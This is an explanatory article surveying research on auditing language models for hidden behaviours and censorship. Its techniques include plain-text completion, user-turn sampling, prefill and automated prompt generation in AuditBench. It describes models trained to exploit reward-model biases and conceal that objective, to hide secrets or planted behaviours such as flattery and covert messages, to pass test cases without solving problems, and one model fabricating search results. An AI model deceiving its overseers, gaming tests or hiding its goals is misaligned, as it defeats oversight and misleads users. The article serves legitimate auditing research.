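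On average, one plain-text continuation from DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 61.8% of the reference facts. If each fact had that chance of appearing in each continuation, the probability that all ten would miss a particular fact would be (1 − 0.618)¹⁰, or less than 0.01%. In fact, 11.4% of the facts never appeared in any of the ten, so the continuations evidently kept missing the same ones. DeepSeek-R1 may never have learned some of these, but few-shot prompting left only 4.4% of the reference facts unmentioned, so the model could mention most of the missing ones. An auditor who has already drawn ten continuations will probably learn more from a new opening than from another ten.

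### The other techniques in the study

In few-shot prompting, the question follows 16 other questions with truthful answers in the same chat. Casademunt and colleagues took those questions from TruthfulQA, a set designed to elicit common misconceptions, and used the target model's own answers after removing the untruthful ones. The technique works without control of the chat template because commercial interfaces generally let developers supply invented earlier replies.

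On Qwen3-32B, few-shot prompting and raw text completion worked about equally well. Few-shot prompting had a slightly higher honesty score and mentioned many more facts per answer, while raw text completion produced fewer answers with falsehoods. On Qwen3-VL-8B, few-shot answers mentioned more facts than chat answers but contained falsehoods slightly more often. Among the large models, few-shot prompting and raw text completion performed similarly on DeepSeek-R1, but on Qwen3.5-397B raw text completion had a much higher honesty score (75.6 versus 50.5). Casademunt and colleagues say the two techniques performed very similarly on the large models, which fits only the DeepSeek-R1 results.

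Assistant prefill gave about half the improvement of raw text completion on Qwen3-32B and a third on Qwen3-VL-8B. The researchers turned each question into the start of a statement and placed it in the assistant's turn. An assistant can still finish such a sentence with a denial. In one case, the researchers gave Qwen3-VL-8B the start of a sentence about the restrictions on Tibetan Buddhism that human rights groups have reported. The model wrote that the reports were not accurate and contradicted 22 reference facts. When completing plain text, the same model answered the question by listing closed monasteries, detained religious figures and bans on ceremonies.

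Prefill was particularly disadvantaged on this model because the model produces a reasoning trace even when the prompt closes the reasoning section immediately. With reasoning models, an auditor can instead write the first words of the reasoning and let the model continue. Bau Lab's *Auditing AI Bias*, an earlier audit of DeepSeek, used a technique of this kind called thought-token forcing.

Honesty fine-tuning did best on the smaller model. The researchers trained both models on conversations unrelated to Chinese politics, in which the user asks whether the assistant's previous reply was fully honest and the assistant answers truthfully. Qwen3-VL-8B's honesty score rose to 40.2, and its pooled share of facts mentioned rose to 73.2%, compared with 60.9% for raw text completion. On Qwen3-32B, raw text completion had the higher share, at 85.1% compared with 77.3% for fine-tuning.

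Fine-tuning also changes the model being audited, which makes the results harder to interpret. Training on Alpaca, a standard instruction dataset with no special emphasis on honesty, also raised honesty scores. The gain disappeared when DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrote the Alpaca answers. Casademunt and colleagues think the original answers may have moved the models towards non-Chinese values, or that any fine-tuning may undo some of the censorship. Raw text completion doesn't change the parameters, so its output comes from the model the developer released.

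### What else could produce the gains

Plain-text continuations are notably longer than the output of the prefill techniques, and Casademunt and colleagues think this is why raw text completion mentions more facts. Length probably does inflate the fact counts and, through completeness, the honesty score. Longer texts also have more room for mistakes, yet the share of texts with a falsehood fell on both Qwen3 models. On Qwen3-32B, raw text completion mentioned hardly more facts than assistant prefill (53.5% against 52.3%), but its honesty score was almost ten points higher. An auditor could limit the effect of length by cutting off every continuation where the first answer ends.

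A control for the few-shot experiment raises another worry. Casademunt and colleagues replaced the truthful examples with responses to random chat messages unrelated to truthfulness, and Qwen3-32B's honesty score still rose notably. They conclude that most of the benefit comes from filling the context, and suggest that censorship training may affect answers less in long conversations than in response to a single question. The benefit peaked at 16 examples and was smaller at 32.

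The plain-text opening also puts a few extra lines of text before the answer, but only a few. Some of its effect could come from separating the question from the answer, regardless of what the text says. A fair control would keep the question and still omit the chat template, but replace the commentary on censorship with a passage of equal length on an unrelated subject.

Removing the template can change a model's accuracy even on questions whose answers it was not trained to conceal. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), a study of how models use their layers, tested six models on 200 mathematics questions with and without the chat template, keeping the content of the prompt the same. All six were less accurate with the template, most of them substantially. Developers do not train models to conceal the answers to mathematics problems, so disclosure cannot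 explain the difference. Finding out how much of the gain in the censorship study has the same cause would require asking the Qwen3 models about uncontroversial history with and without the template.

The opening itself is the most serious complication for an auditor. It describes the assistant as Chinese and censored, and its reply as following the party line, and it states that an objective answer would be different. A model could respond by simply writing the opposite of the official position. On these topics the opposite is often close to the truth, so its answer would match some of the broader reference facts.

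When completing plain text, Qwen3-32B gave the name of Liu Xiaobo's wife, Liu Xia, and the year of his prize. It could not have got these details by reversing an official statement. Its details were not always right, and one continuation said he was serving a suspended sentence when he was in prison. With other techniques, the same model invented names for his wife, including Zhang Lili and Wang Jie. The researchers used reference facts to separate what the model knew from what it made up, but an auditor investigating a real secret has no such list.

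The design also makes it hard to separate the effect of removing the template from the effect of naming a speaker. The study's system prompts come closest to testing a truthful speaker with the template in place. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the best one described the model as a neutral encyclopedia that gives complete and unbiased information. The honesty score rose only from 17.2 to 19.8, and refusals doubled to 35.4%. A truthful role therefore does little for this model inside the assistant's turn. But unlike the commentary, the system prompt contains neither a censored reply nor an analysis of one, so the two conditions differ in more than the template. A researcher could separate the effects by testing the whole commentary in an ordinary user message and, separately, the bare question as plain text.

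### When the auditor has no suspicion yet

Casademunt and colleagues could write their opening because Chinese political censorship is well known. They knew that the models were withholding something, for whom, and on which 12 subjects, so the prompt lacked only the facts themselves. An auditor with a new commercial model usually knows none of this. An opening that announces a censored AI would also prompt the model to supply a suppressed truth whether or not one existed. Casademunt and colleagues used the opening only on censored topics, so their results don't show how often this error occurs.

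Some continuations also seem to help find censored topics. After answering, the large models often wrote more examples of questions that a Chinese AI would evade and an unbiased one would answer. DeepSeek-R1 started from a question about Falun Gong detainees and then invented exchanges about Taiwan, Hong Kong, Xinjiang, Tiananmen Square and Xi Jinping. An auditor who knew of only one subject the model censored could use these topics as leads.

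The leads may be weak evidence about the model that wrote them, however. Many web pages describe what Chinese chatbots will not discuss, so a model with no censorship training could probably write a similar list after the words "censored Chinese AI". The auditor should give the same opening to an unrelated model and look for topics that only the audited model adds. If nobody has written about a secret, such as a preference for Halden hotels, a model would have no public list to draw on.

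A more neutral approach is to ask questions on many subjects twice, once in chat and once as plain text with an opening that accuses nobody, and look for subjects where the answers disagree. The auditor would not need to guess the subject in advance. Casademunt and colleagues asked 960 questions to find their 100, and a search across all subjects would need many more, but generating the answers takes little compute. Deciding which of two conflicting answers is false would take more work, although Casademunt and colleagues also found that censored models can often detect their own false answers.

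Such a comparison would suit suppressed facts much better than hidden behaviours. Pretraining documents describe the Tiananmen Square protests many times, so a model can report what happened when it continues text by many kinds of writer. A behaviour that a developer trains into the model afterwards may not appear in any document. The AuditBench model that flatters Anthropic's employees could answer every question about the world identically in both layouts and still flatter them. To expose this behaviour in plain text, the auditor would need an opening that leads the model to write about itself.

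## Having the model write the user's turn

The user in a chat might describe the assistant from outside, for example by complaining that it keeps suggesting the same hotels or asking why it ends every answer with a film recommendation. An auditor can therefore get text about the assistant by having the model write the user's turn, without inventing a magazine or a team of reviewers. To do this, the auditor keeps the chat template but ends the prompt with the marker that opens a user turn.

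### How much the auditor writes

Versions of the technique differ in how much text the auditor supplies before the model starts writing. In the most directive version, as in the Halden example, the auditor begins the user's message and stops just before the information they want. The samples are short and easy to score, but the auditor must already know what kind of secret to look for.

An auditor can instead supply a question and the assistant's refusal, then open a new user turn and leave it blank, so that the model writes the whole message. Many of these messages will be useless, because a user who has just read a refusal may accept it or change the subject. A message that brings up Halden is better evidence than a completed sentence, because nothing in the prompt called for a name. The auditor can write the assistant's answer or sample it from the model. A sampled answer may already show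 the hidden behaviour, and the next user message may then only be commenting on that answer.

The model can also write both sides of the conversation. Software normally stops generating when the model produces the marker that closes a turn. Without that stopping rule, the model answers the user message it has just written, writes another user message, and so on. The auditor then sees the assistant's responses as well as the requests, which helps when looking for a behaviour. But concealment training affects the assistant's responses, so the auditor has to score the two roles separately.

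An auditor with no suspicions about a model can still start from an empty conversation. The auditor supplies only the markers that begin a conversation and open the user's first turn, then samples many times. The model generates likely opening messages, which depend heavily on the conversations in its training data.

### The 2025 auditing game

Later papers trace the use of user-turn sampling for auditing to a game that Anthropic researchers organised in 2025, in which four teams of people investigated a model with a hidden objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe the game in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* and rebuild its test model from openly available parts. Cywiński and colleagues credit the game's researchers with the hypothesis that training a model to conceal something may not carry over to what it writes in the user's turn.

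The hidden objective was to exploit biases in reward models. In one common kind of training, a reward model scores a chat model's answers, and the chat model learns to write answers that score well. If the reward model has a bias, such as giving recipes higher scores when they contain chocolate, the chat model can learn to exploit it. The researchers who ran the game first trained their model on synthetic documents describing 52 such biases. They then trained it to exploit the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

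According to Sheshadri and colleagues, 1.2% of user-turn samples in the original study revealed information about the biases, compared with 11.4% of third-person samples, which are raw text completions that discuss the assistant. At those rates, an auditor would need about 250 user-turn samples to have a 95% chance of at least one disclosure, but only about 25 third-person samples. The auditor would still have to recognise the disclosure among the other samples.

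The original researchers had also started each synthetic document with a fixed tag, as Slocum and colleagues did later, so that the model would not reveal its objective when given an empty prompt.

### The open replication

Sheshadri and colleagues built their version from Llama 3.3 70B in three stages. They first trained it on the same documents, but without the tag. They then gave it pairs of answers to the same request and trained it to prefer the answer that exploited more biases. For the last stage, concealment training, Claude wrote conversations designed to extract a confession, sometimes supplying the first words of the test model's answer, and they trained the model to prefer answers that hid its objective over those that revealed it.

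After each stage, they drew 100 samples with each of the two methods and counted those that mentioned reward models. Both methods revealed the objective after the first two stages, and third-person sampling did so more often. After concealment training, both rates fell to near zero, and the model almost stopped confessing to an automated questioner, even one that knew the biases in advance. It still exploited the biases about as often as before.

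The concealment examples trained only what the model said as the assistant, yet the model also stopped disclosing the objective when it wrote as other speakers. Marks and colleagues' coin-flip experiment had suggested that the effects of training could spread to the user's turn, and here they spread enough to make an audit fail.

For user-turn sampling, however, the replication may not contradict the original study. If the true rate were still 1.2%, 100 samples would contain at most two disclosures about 88% of the time, so a result near zero is roughly what we would expect. The third-person sampling result does differ from the original, because at a rate of 11.4%, 100 samples would contain at most two disclosures less than 0.1% of the time.

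The missing tag cannot explain this difference, since leaving it out should have made leaks more likely. The underlying models and the training also differed, with the original using reinforcement learning. The way Sheshadri and colleagues generated their concealment examples may also have contributed. They produced the favoured answers by telling the model never to mention reward models or studies of AI, so many training pairs contrasted text that mentioned these subjects with text that did not. A model can fit such pairs by making the assistant discreet or by mentioning reward models less in every context, including the user's turn. Having the model continue an encyclopaedia article about reward models would help to separate these two possibilities, because only a general reluctance should affect the article.

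Their sample texts also show how hard a disclosure can be to recognise. In one prompt, the user had asked about a hidden goal, and the assistant had denied having one while remarking that July has 31.0 days. Before concealment training, the model wrote a user message that complained about the unnecessary decimal places and referred to studies of this habit in AI models. The complaint could have been a response to the "31.0", but the mention of studies probably came from the training documents, which attribute the biases to research at Oxford. The message didn't mention reward models, so an auditor who didn't know what the model had been trained on could have taken it for a remark about formatting. After concealment training, the simulated user only asked about the assistant's purpose.

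Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that simple black-box methods fail on their model. They had more success examining its internal activity, where they found a feature that responded both when the model exploited a bias and when it read the training documents. They did not run a new game, so they are unsure whether this feature would have led a team to the objective.

### Three models that keep a secret

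Cywiński and colleagues report much better results for user-turn sampling on their three kinds of secret-keeping model. The word-game models hide "gold", "moon" or "flag". Another model, built from Llama 3.3 70B, follows an encoded instruction that accompanies the user's request, such as one to answer in the style of a telegram. The instruction is in Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into letters, digits and a few symbols. The researchers also trained separate gender models for male and female users.

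The researchers used Gemma 3 4B as the auditor for the word and the gender, and Llama 3.1 8B for the encoded instruction. They chose Llama because it cannot decode Base64 and so could not read the secret directly. They told each auditor what kind of secret to expect, then showed it a direct question, the test model's reply and the output of one elicitation technique. For user-turn sampling, that output was the test model's most likely completion of the user's message.

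The table shows the main results for direct questions. The scores for the word and the gender are percentages of correct guesses. For the encoded instruction, the auditor made five guesses, GPT-4 rated how close each was to the true instruction, and the score is the highest of the five ratings, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| What the auditor saw | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
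| Question and reply only | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Also examples of an assistant revealing other secrets | 1.5 | 18.0 | 56.1 |
| Also the best readout of internal activity | 4.1 | 52.2 | 87.0 |
| Also assistant prefill | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| Also user-turn sampling | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

User-turn sampling did best in all three columns. Its 97.7% on gender is about 95% of the way from chance (50%) to a perfect score. The score is an average over the male and female models, so a model that named the same gender regardless of its training would also have scored 50%.

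The readouts of internal activity were at some disadvantage because they gave the auditor long lists of words or descriptions, which a model as small as the auditor handles poorly. By contrast, a completed sentence such as "I am a woman" needs almost no interpretation. The researchers split the task into stages to compensate for the readouts' disadvantage.

Assistant prefill was only 0.9 points behind on the encoded instruction and 2.2 behind on gender, so most of the gain over a direct question was available without leaving the assistant's turn. In these models, concealment seems to depend on how the answer begins, and once the auditor has written the beginning, it matters little whether the user or the assistant is speaking. These results show that the technique can work, but they provide little evidence about whether the change of speaker is the reason.

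The encoded instruction is also an unusual secret because it is already in the prompt. Llama could decode some Base64 before the researchers trained it. When the simulated user's message begins to state the string's meaning, the model only has to decode the string. The score shows that concealment training did not stop the model from decoding when it wrote as the user, but the model did not need to have learned the secret in training.

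The gender models come closer to testing hidden knowledge because their training data contains no sentence about the user's gender for them to repeat. They could still be echoing that data, though. A published training answer for the female model gives the daily iron intake "for most women aged 19-50". After training on hundreds of such answers, a model may complete "I am" with "a woman" because the answers often mention women, even if it has stored nothing about the user.

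Cywiński and colleagues noticed a related problem during training. The gender models often confused questions about the user's gender with questions about their own, so the researchers added 75 examples in which the assistant replies that, as an AI, it has no gender. An auditor could test whether the association extends beyond the user by having the simulated user describe a neighbour or a colleague. If the female model makes those people women too, it has learned a general tendency rather than a fact about the user.

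### The cost of choosing the wording

These scores come from the best prompt that Cywiński and colleagues tested for each kind of model. For the word and gender models, they combined ten assistant replies with ten openings for the user's message and tested all 100 pairs on a separate set of questions. For the encoded instruction, they tested 25 pairs. The chosen openings were "Could it be:" for the word and "For your information, I am:" for the gender.

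They describe user-turn sampling as highly sensitive to such choices, much like assistant prefill, and they list a score for each prefill wording. On the gender models, ten slightly different wordings of a prefill announcing the user's gender scored between 44.6% and 88.0%, with an average of about 59%, not far above chance. Wording mattered much less for the encoded instruction, where all ten prefills scored at least 98%.

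An auditor of an ordinary model can't pick the best of 100 prompts, because that requires knowing the secret. The auditor has to try many wordings and look for an answer that keeps recurring. If the average user-turn prompt is about as weak as the average prefill, only a narrow majority of answers would give the right gender, and the auditor would need many samples to distinguish that result from the model's ordinary preference for one gender. The auditor could measure that preference by giving the same prompts to a version of the model without the suspected training.

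### Why the secret word stayed hidden

Every technique did badly when the auditor asked for the secret word directly. User-turn sampling did best, at 7.2%. When the prompt instead played the game by asking for a hint, the same small auditor guessed the word from the reply 42.1% of the time. In a behavioural audit, observing the behaviour can reveal more than anything the model writes about it.

Cywiński and colleagues think the training strongly suppressed the token for the English word. They investigated this by prefilling the assistant's response with a promise to say the word and nothing else. In 1,000 completions, the "gold" model rarely refused, but it usually gave a wrong word, such as "secret".

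They then asked for the word in 20 other languages. The model still refused when given only this request, but adding the assistant prefill greatly raised the success rate. The translations of "gold" are different tokens, which training had not suppressed, so the model could still express the concept. Cywiński and colleagues think the effect is peculiar to how they trained this model.

They ran this test only in the assistant's turn. In the user's turn, the failure could also happen because the user in a guessing game isn't supposed to know the answer. In the published training conversations, users guess "diamond", "platinum" and "copper", and the secret word never appears in the training data. A model that has learned from these conversations how users play should write wrong guesses. In terms of the speaker mixture, this user would be an uninformed outsider, whereas a user who states their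 own gender is about as well informed as a speaker can be.

Sampling the user's guess in French or Polish would help separate the explanations. If only the English token is suppressed, success should rise as it did with assistant prefill. If the model is imitating an ignorant guesser, the guesses should be just as wrong in those languages. The same approach might help with the replicated auditing game, where concealment training may have suppressed the phrase "reward model" for every speaker. An auditor could ask for a paraphrase or translation and look for the idea instead of the phrase.

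### Censored models and the user who stops early

A short user message can easily contain a secret word or a gender. The censored Qwen3 models that Casademunt and colleagues tested are a harder case, because a full answer to one of the researchers' questions contains many facts. For Qwen3-32B, the researchers let the model answer normally, then began the user's next message with "No," followed by the question restated as an unfinished claim. For the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, the opening that worked best on the tuning questions was "Are you sure? According to my sources".

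The next table compares this with ordinary chat. The first two rows score single answers, while the last two pool the ten answers to each question.

| Measure | Qwen3-32B: ordinary chat | Qwen3-32B: user-turn sampling | Qwen3-VL-8B: ordinary chat | Qwen3-VL-8B: user-turn sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty score | 42.8 | 37.9 | 17.2 | 15.5 |
| Answers with a falsehood | 36.6% | 40.6% | 45.4% | 14.9% |
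| Facts mentioned | 68.8% | 53.6% | 26.5% | 18.4% |
| Facts that never came up | 9.0% | 25.4% | 29.8% | 60.9% |

The technique almost eliminated refusals, with none for Qwen3-32B and 0.2% for the smaller model, but both models' honesty scores fell slightly. The smaller model's drop in falsehoods is misleading because it tended to end the user's message after a few words, which left little room for any claim, true or false.

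Qwen3-32B failed in a different way. It usually completed the user's message and then went on to write the assistant's reply, which was almost always still censored and often false. These replies made up much of the text that the researchers scored. The same thing happened when the prompt left out the model's own first answer, so that answer was not the cause.

The score of 37.9 therefore partly measures the assistant's second attempt at the question. Scoring only the user's words would better measure what the model reveals in that role, but the score might not be much higher, because people who object to an answer seldom list a dozen facts. The user's turn can still contain facts missing from the assistant's answers. In one published example, Qwen3-32B's simulated user objected that China had reportedly restricted the Uyghur language in schools and replaced it with Mandarin. In ordinary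 chat, the model had answered the same question by saying that the government had always protected Uyghur traditions.

The speaker apparently needs both the knowledge and a reason to set it out at length. The "Unbiased AI" in the plain-text prompt had such a reason. An auditor who wants to stay in the user's turn could supply one by having the user start pasting an encyclopaedia entry into the message.

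### Use on commercial models

Sheshadri and colleagues say that methods from the auditing game informed later audits of production models. Casademunt and colleagues list three earlier reports of success with user-turn sampling: the auditing game, the secret-keeping models and Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5. A system card describes a model and the tests its developer ran before release.

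Casademunt and colleagues cite the system card for a case in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated a report of search results that it knew the user could not check. They don't say whether user-turn sampling helped find this case, and they don't give a success rate from the system card.

A success in a system card also differs from one in the secret-word experiment because nobody planted a secret, so there is no known answer to check the result against. A developer can partly make up for this by searching its training data for the source of a suspicious user message, or by giving the same prompt to earlier versions of the model. Outside auditors usually don't have access to the training data or the earlier versions.

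### What comes out of an empty conversation

When a model starts a conversation by writing the user's message itself, that message can closely resemble those it saw in training. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured this resemblance in *Extracting alignment data in open models*. Developers usually introduce the chat template only after pretraining, so a model should associate the template's markers with the data used in that later training. Xu and colleagues had already used the markers to generate new training data, and suspected that some of it reproduced the original training data.

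Checking this requires a model whose training data is public. Barbero and colleagues used OLMo 2 13B, from the Allen Institute for AI, which was trained on a public set of about 939,000 example conversations. They gave the model only the start-of-text marker and the marker that opens a user turn, then generated a million samples. OLMo usually wrote both the user's question and the answer.

For each sample, Barbero and colleagues searched for the closest training example with an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They counted a sample as memorised if its similarity to that example was at least 0.95 out of 1. They estimate that comparing texts character by character instead undercounts memorisation by at least a factor of ten. For example, one sample asked for the value of 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432 and offered five answers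 to choose from, and a training example contained the same question with some different wrong options. The two scored 0.986 by meaning but only 0.699 by characters, below the usual threshold of 0.9.

In 1,000 samples from each of two prompts, the average score against the closest training example was 0.857 with only the start-of-text marker and 0.892 with the user marker added. Even the higher average is well below the threshold, so most of what the model writes resembles the training data without copying it. The model reproduced some examples much more faithfully than others, especially those that had many near-duplicates or resembled documents from earlier stages of training.

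The samples were close enough to the original data to replace it for many purposes. Barbero and colleagues trained a smaller OLMo model on about 930,000 filtered samples, and it performed about as well on most tests as a model trained on the real data. It was slightly better on school mathematics problems (78.5% against 73.8%) but clearly worse at following precise instructions (50.3% against 66.2%).

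More surprisingly, the method also recovered questions used in reinforcement learning. In this training, the model receives a question, writes an answer and gets a reward if the answer is correct, so nothing directly trains it to write the question. Yet Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained this way on public mathematics problems, reproduced some of the questions word for word. The probability of some questions rose during this training from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. Barbero and colleagues don't know why this happens.

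This result means that training on the assistant's answers can also leave traces in the user's turn. Those traces could be especially useful to auditors when a model has learned a behaviour from example conversations. The model may be unable to describe the behaviour, but the user requests it generates may resemble those used to train it. For example, the AuditBench model that flatters Anthropic's employees might open unusually many conversations as somebody who works there. The auditor could then send such messages in ordinary chat and compare the answers with those that other users get.

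Barbero and colleagues did not look for hidden behaviours, and they studied only open models because providers of closed models control the template. The method could also produce very few relevant messages. If 500 of a million training conversations show the hidden behaviour and the model reproduces its training data in proportion, about one message in 2,000 would resemble those conversations. An auditor who drew 10,000 messages would have to find about five such messages among thousands of ordinary requests for code, recipes and homework help.

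## Generating and sifting prompts automatically

An auditor who samples narrowly has to guess which wording will work, and sampling widely soon produces more text than a person can read. Language models can help with both problems. One model writes the openings, the audited model continues them, and an investigator agent reads the results and forms hypotheses. AuditBench tested this approach with raw text completion, user-turn sampling and assistant prefill.

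### One round of an automated audit

Each AuditBench run lets the investigator agent chat normally with the test model and, in most conditions, gives it one extra tool. With a prompt-generating tool, the agent requests a batch of 20 or 100 openings and can add a short hint about what to explore. An auxiliary model writes the openings. The software then runs the test model on each one, cuts the output off at 128 tokens and returns all the openings and outputs to the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, as both the agent and the auxiliary model.

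To audit the Halden model, the agent might start with 100 openings and no hint. If four of the continuations mention Halden hotels, it can ask for 20 more openings with the hint "hotel recommendations". It then returns to ordinary chat to test the hypothesis that the completions suggest, asking for hotels in several cities and, as a control, asking about restaurants and airlines. AuditBench instructs the agent to work this way, changing one detail at a time and comparing the answers with a neutral baseline.

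The auxiliary model writes a different kind of prompt for each sampling method. For raw text completion, it writes the beginnings of documents such as letters, internal memos, log files and diary entries, or sentences that break off just before something sensitive. For user-turn sampling, it writes a system message, sometimes followed by an exchange between a user and the assistant. For assistant prefill, it writes a question and the first words of the answer. The auxiliary model is told that the test model has a planted behaviour related to AI safety, but not which one.

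### How AuditBench hides a behaviour

Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to play PRISM-4, a model from an invented company, Nexus Research. Some of the 14 behaviours they implanted, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others need a particular context. One model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another hides messages about AI welfare in its text when the context suggests that the text will become training data. They made four versions of each behaviour, one for each combination of implanting method and concealment training.

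For transcript training, the researchers used 3,000 conversations designed to bring out the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones, and trained the model only on the assistant's words. For document training, they used 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which researchers observed the behaviour in PRISM-4. The background story also includes PRISM-4's denials.

To prepare the concealment training, an automated questioner tried to extract confessions, with and without writing the first words of the assistant's answer (assistant prefill). Another model rewrote the confessions so that they revealed nothing. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the test model learned to imitate the rewritten answers. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) also used the original confessions, as examples of what to avoid, and reduced confessions more than SFT did. Because the questioner attacked only the assistant's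 turn, concealment training taught the models to resist assistant prefill but not raw text completion or user-turn sampling, which puts prefill at a disadvantage in the comparison.

Sheshadri and colleagues later found a fault in their KTO data. On average, 11.2% of the training pairs had a user's message as the desired output instead of an assistant's answer, so some KTO models learned to continue past the end of their own answers and write the user's reply. This was a serious problem because the benchmark includes user-turn sampling, in which a model writes as the user. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated all the experiments. In the worst affected model, the share of responses flagged for invented user replies fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false positives.

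The success rates below come from the repeated experiments. They differ somewhat from those Sheshadri and colleagues announced in March 2026, which included a rate of about 37% for ordinary chat.

### What generated prompts add

The agent makes its ten guesses after writing 25,000 tokens. It can assume that a behaviour exists, and wrong guesses carry no penalty, so the success rate shows how often it finds the behaviour but doesn't measure false alarms.

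With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. When it could also use raw text completion, user-turn sampling or assistant prefill but had to write each prompt itself, it succeeded in 34.5% to 35.0%. With an auxiliary model writing the prompts, the rates were much higher:

| Sampling method | Success rate with generated prompts | Gain over ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text completion | 58.0% | 22.5 points |
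| User-turn sampling | 53.2% | 17.7 points |
| Assistant prefill | 51.6% | 16.1 points |

These were the three best of the 13 tool sets tested. Each rate comes from 896 runs (56 × 16), so chance could easily move it by one or two points. The gains from generated prompts are far too large to be chance, but the tools that left the agent to write its own prompts made no detectable difference overall.

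It is less clear how much of the gain came from leaving the assistant's turn. Assistant prefill stays in that turn, yet it produced more than two-thirds of the gain that raw text completion did. User-turn sampling did only 1.6 points better than prefill. Raw text completion beat prefill by 6.4 points, but that lead may be partly due to the concealment training, which included prefill attacks. Much of the improvement could come from trying many varied prompts.

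A direct test would have the auxiliary model write 100 ordinary chat questions and return the assistant's answers. None of the 13 tool sets does this. The closest is Petri, an automated tool that expands written scenarios into conversations with the test model. Sheshadri and colleagues ran its 106 standard scenarios three times on each model and gave the agent summaries of the 50 most concerning or bizarre conversations. The agent succeeded 30.9% of the time, less often than with ordinary chat alone. But Petri's standard scenarios mostly give the model an opportunity for sabotage, which has little to do with most of the planted behaviours, so this is a weak test of how much varied chat questions could help.

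The researchers also developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models, which covered six of the behaviours. This may have raised the success rates a little, because they could discard designs that failed on those models.

### Why the gains depend on training

Most of the gains came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents. Raw text completion with generated prompts succeeded on these models in 86.6% of runs after SFT concealment training and 82.6% after KTO. The overall rate was 58.0%, and each of the four training combinations has 14 models, so the average for the transcript-trained models works out to about 31%.

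The hardest models were those with transcript training followed by KTO. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded on them in 22.2% of runs, compared with 51.3% on document-trained models with SFT concealment training. On the hardest models, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than ordinary chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. With 224 runs per tool, a lead that small could easily be chance.

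The speaker mixture and recitation both predict this pattern. An opening that resembles an internal memo or an official report also resembles the fictional evaluations in the training documents, so the model may repeat content from those documents. AuditBench's success rates cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

The results after KTO are still informative about concealment, because this training reduced confessions to about 2% in document-trained models but lowered the success rate of raw text completion by only four percentage points. In the open replication of the auditing game, by contrast, plain-text disclosures almost disappeared after concealment training. But that study counted explicit disclosures, while an AuditBench agent can succeed after seeing one suggestive completion in a large batch, because it can investigate further in chat.

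User-turn sampling worked most clearly on the model that gives only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. The agent rarely found this behaviour in ordinary chat, and none of the tools that read the model's internal activity helped. With generated prompts for user-turn sampling, the agent found it in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained version. Both versions had SFT concealment training. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic or studied AI systems there. The agent then sent similar messages in chat and compared the model's answers with those it gave other people.

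The transcript-trained version is more surprising because its training covered only the assistant's words. The user's side left traces anyway, as it did in Barbero and colleagues' experiment with reinforcement learning. An auditor should still give the same openings to the unmodified Llama, because it may also invent many users from Anthropic when the system message describes an AI model.

Raw text completion and assistant prefill were equally useful for finding a model's scepticism about AI regulation. In the document-trained version with SFT concealment training, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using ordinary chat, and in 15 of 16 using either method with generated prompts. It found the behaviour in 14 runs using an activation oracle, a tool that describes the model's activations in words. The model shows this scepticism only when a conversation turns to specific legislation,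 and once the agent had picked up the subject from any of these tools, it could test for the behaviour in chat.

An audit can also fail because the planted behaviour is too weak to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) compares 13 AuditBench models with unmodified Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and the researchers had to be confident that its rate was at least 20 percentage points above the unmodified model's. Seven of the 13 passed, which suggests that some failed audits of the Qwen versions may not be due to the auditing tool. AuditBench's main results come from Llama models, all of which showed their behaviour more strongly than unmodified Llama.

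### Why revealing output may not help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator agent. For raw text completion, they gave each test model the word "Dear" and collected 50 continuations. For user-turn sampling, they collected 50 opening messages. A language model then read all the output from one tool and made ten guesses about the behaviour. In a separate test, a judge that knew the behaviour decided whether each output would help an auditor who did not know it.

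Some tools did well in these tests but helped little or not at all when the agent used them. The researchers call this difference the tool-to-agent gap.

One cause is that agents underuse their tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion but no generated prompts, the agent never used raw text completion. Agents that had to write their own text openings succeeded in only about 15% of runs on the behaviours that generated prompts reliably revealed in document-trained models. Agents also used assistant prefill badly, often supplying words that the model would probably have written anyway. The auxiliary model helps because a single request produces up to 100 varied prompts.

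Tools can also distract an agent from what it would otherwise find. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the test model about a third as often as agents with only ordinary chat. Half of them used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that the chat-only agents almost never raised. Petri helped with the model that defers to mistaken users, which the agent identified in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But for the model that withholds information when a user might harm animals, successes fell from 60 of 64 to 37.

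Honesty steering caused a similar problem. This technique alters the model's activations as it writes by adding a pattern associated with honest answers. The altered models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent investigated these false reports. The agent's overall success rate fell to 22.3%.

An agent that has seen good evidence still has to find the right explanation. One test model writes code that passes specific test cases without solving the underlying problem. A readout of its activations pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. Another model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, yet agents interpreted it as an attempt to please the user. A judge that already knows the behaviour can easily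 recognise such evidence, so tests that use such a judge will overestimate how much a tool helps an auditor who starts with no hypothesis.

Some of this gap may be due to the agent rather than the tools. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that a more capable agent may need less help writing prompts. A stronger agent would still benefit from a shorter list of outputs with the most unusual ones at the top.

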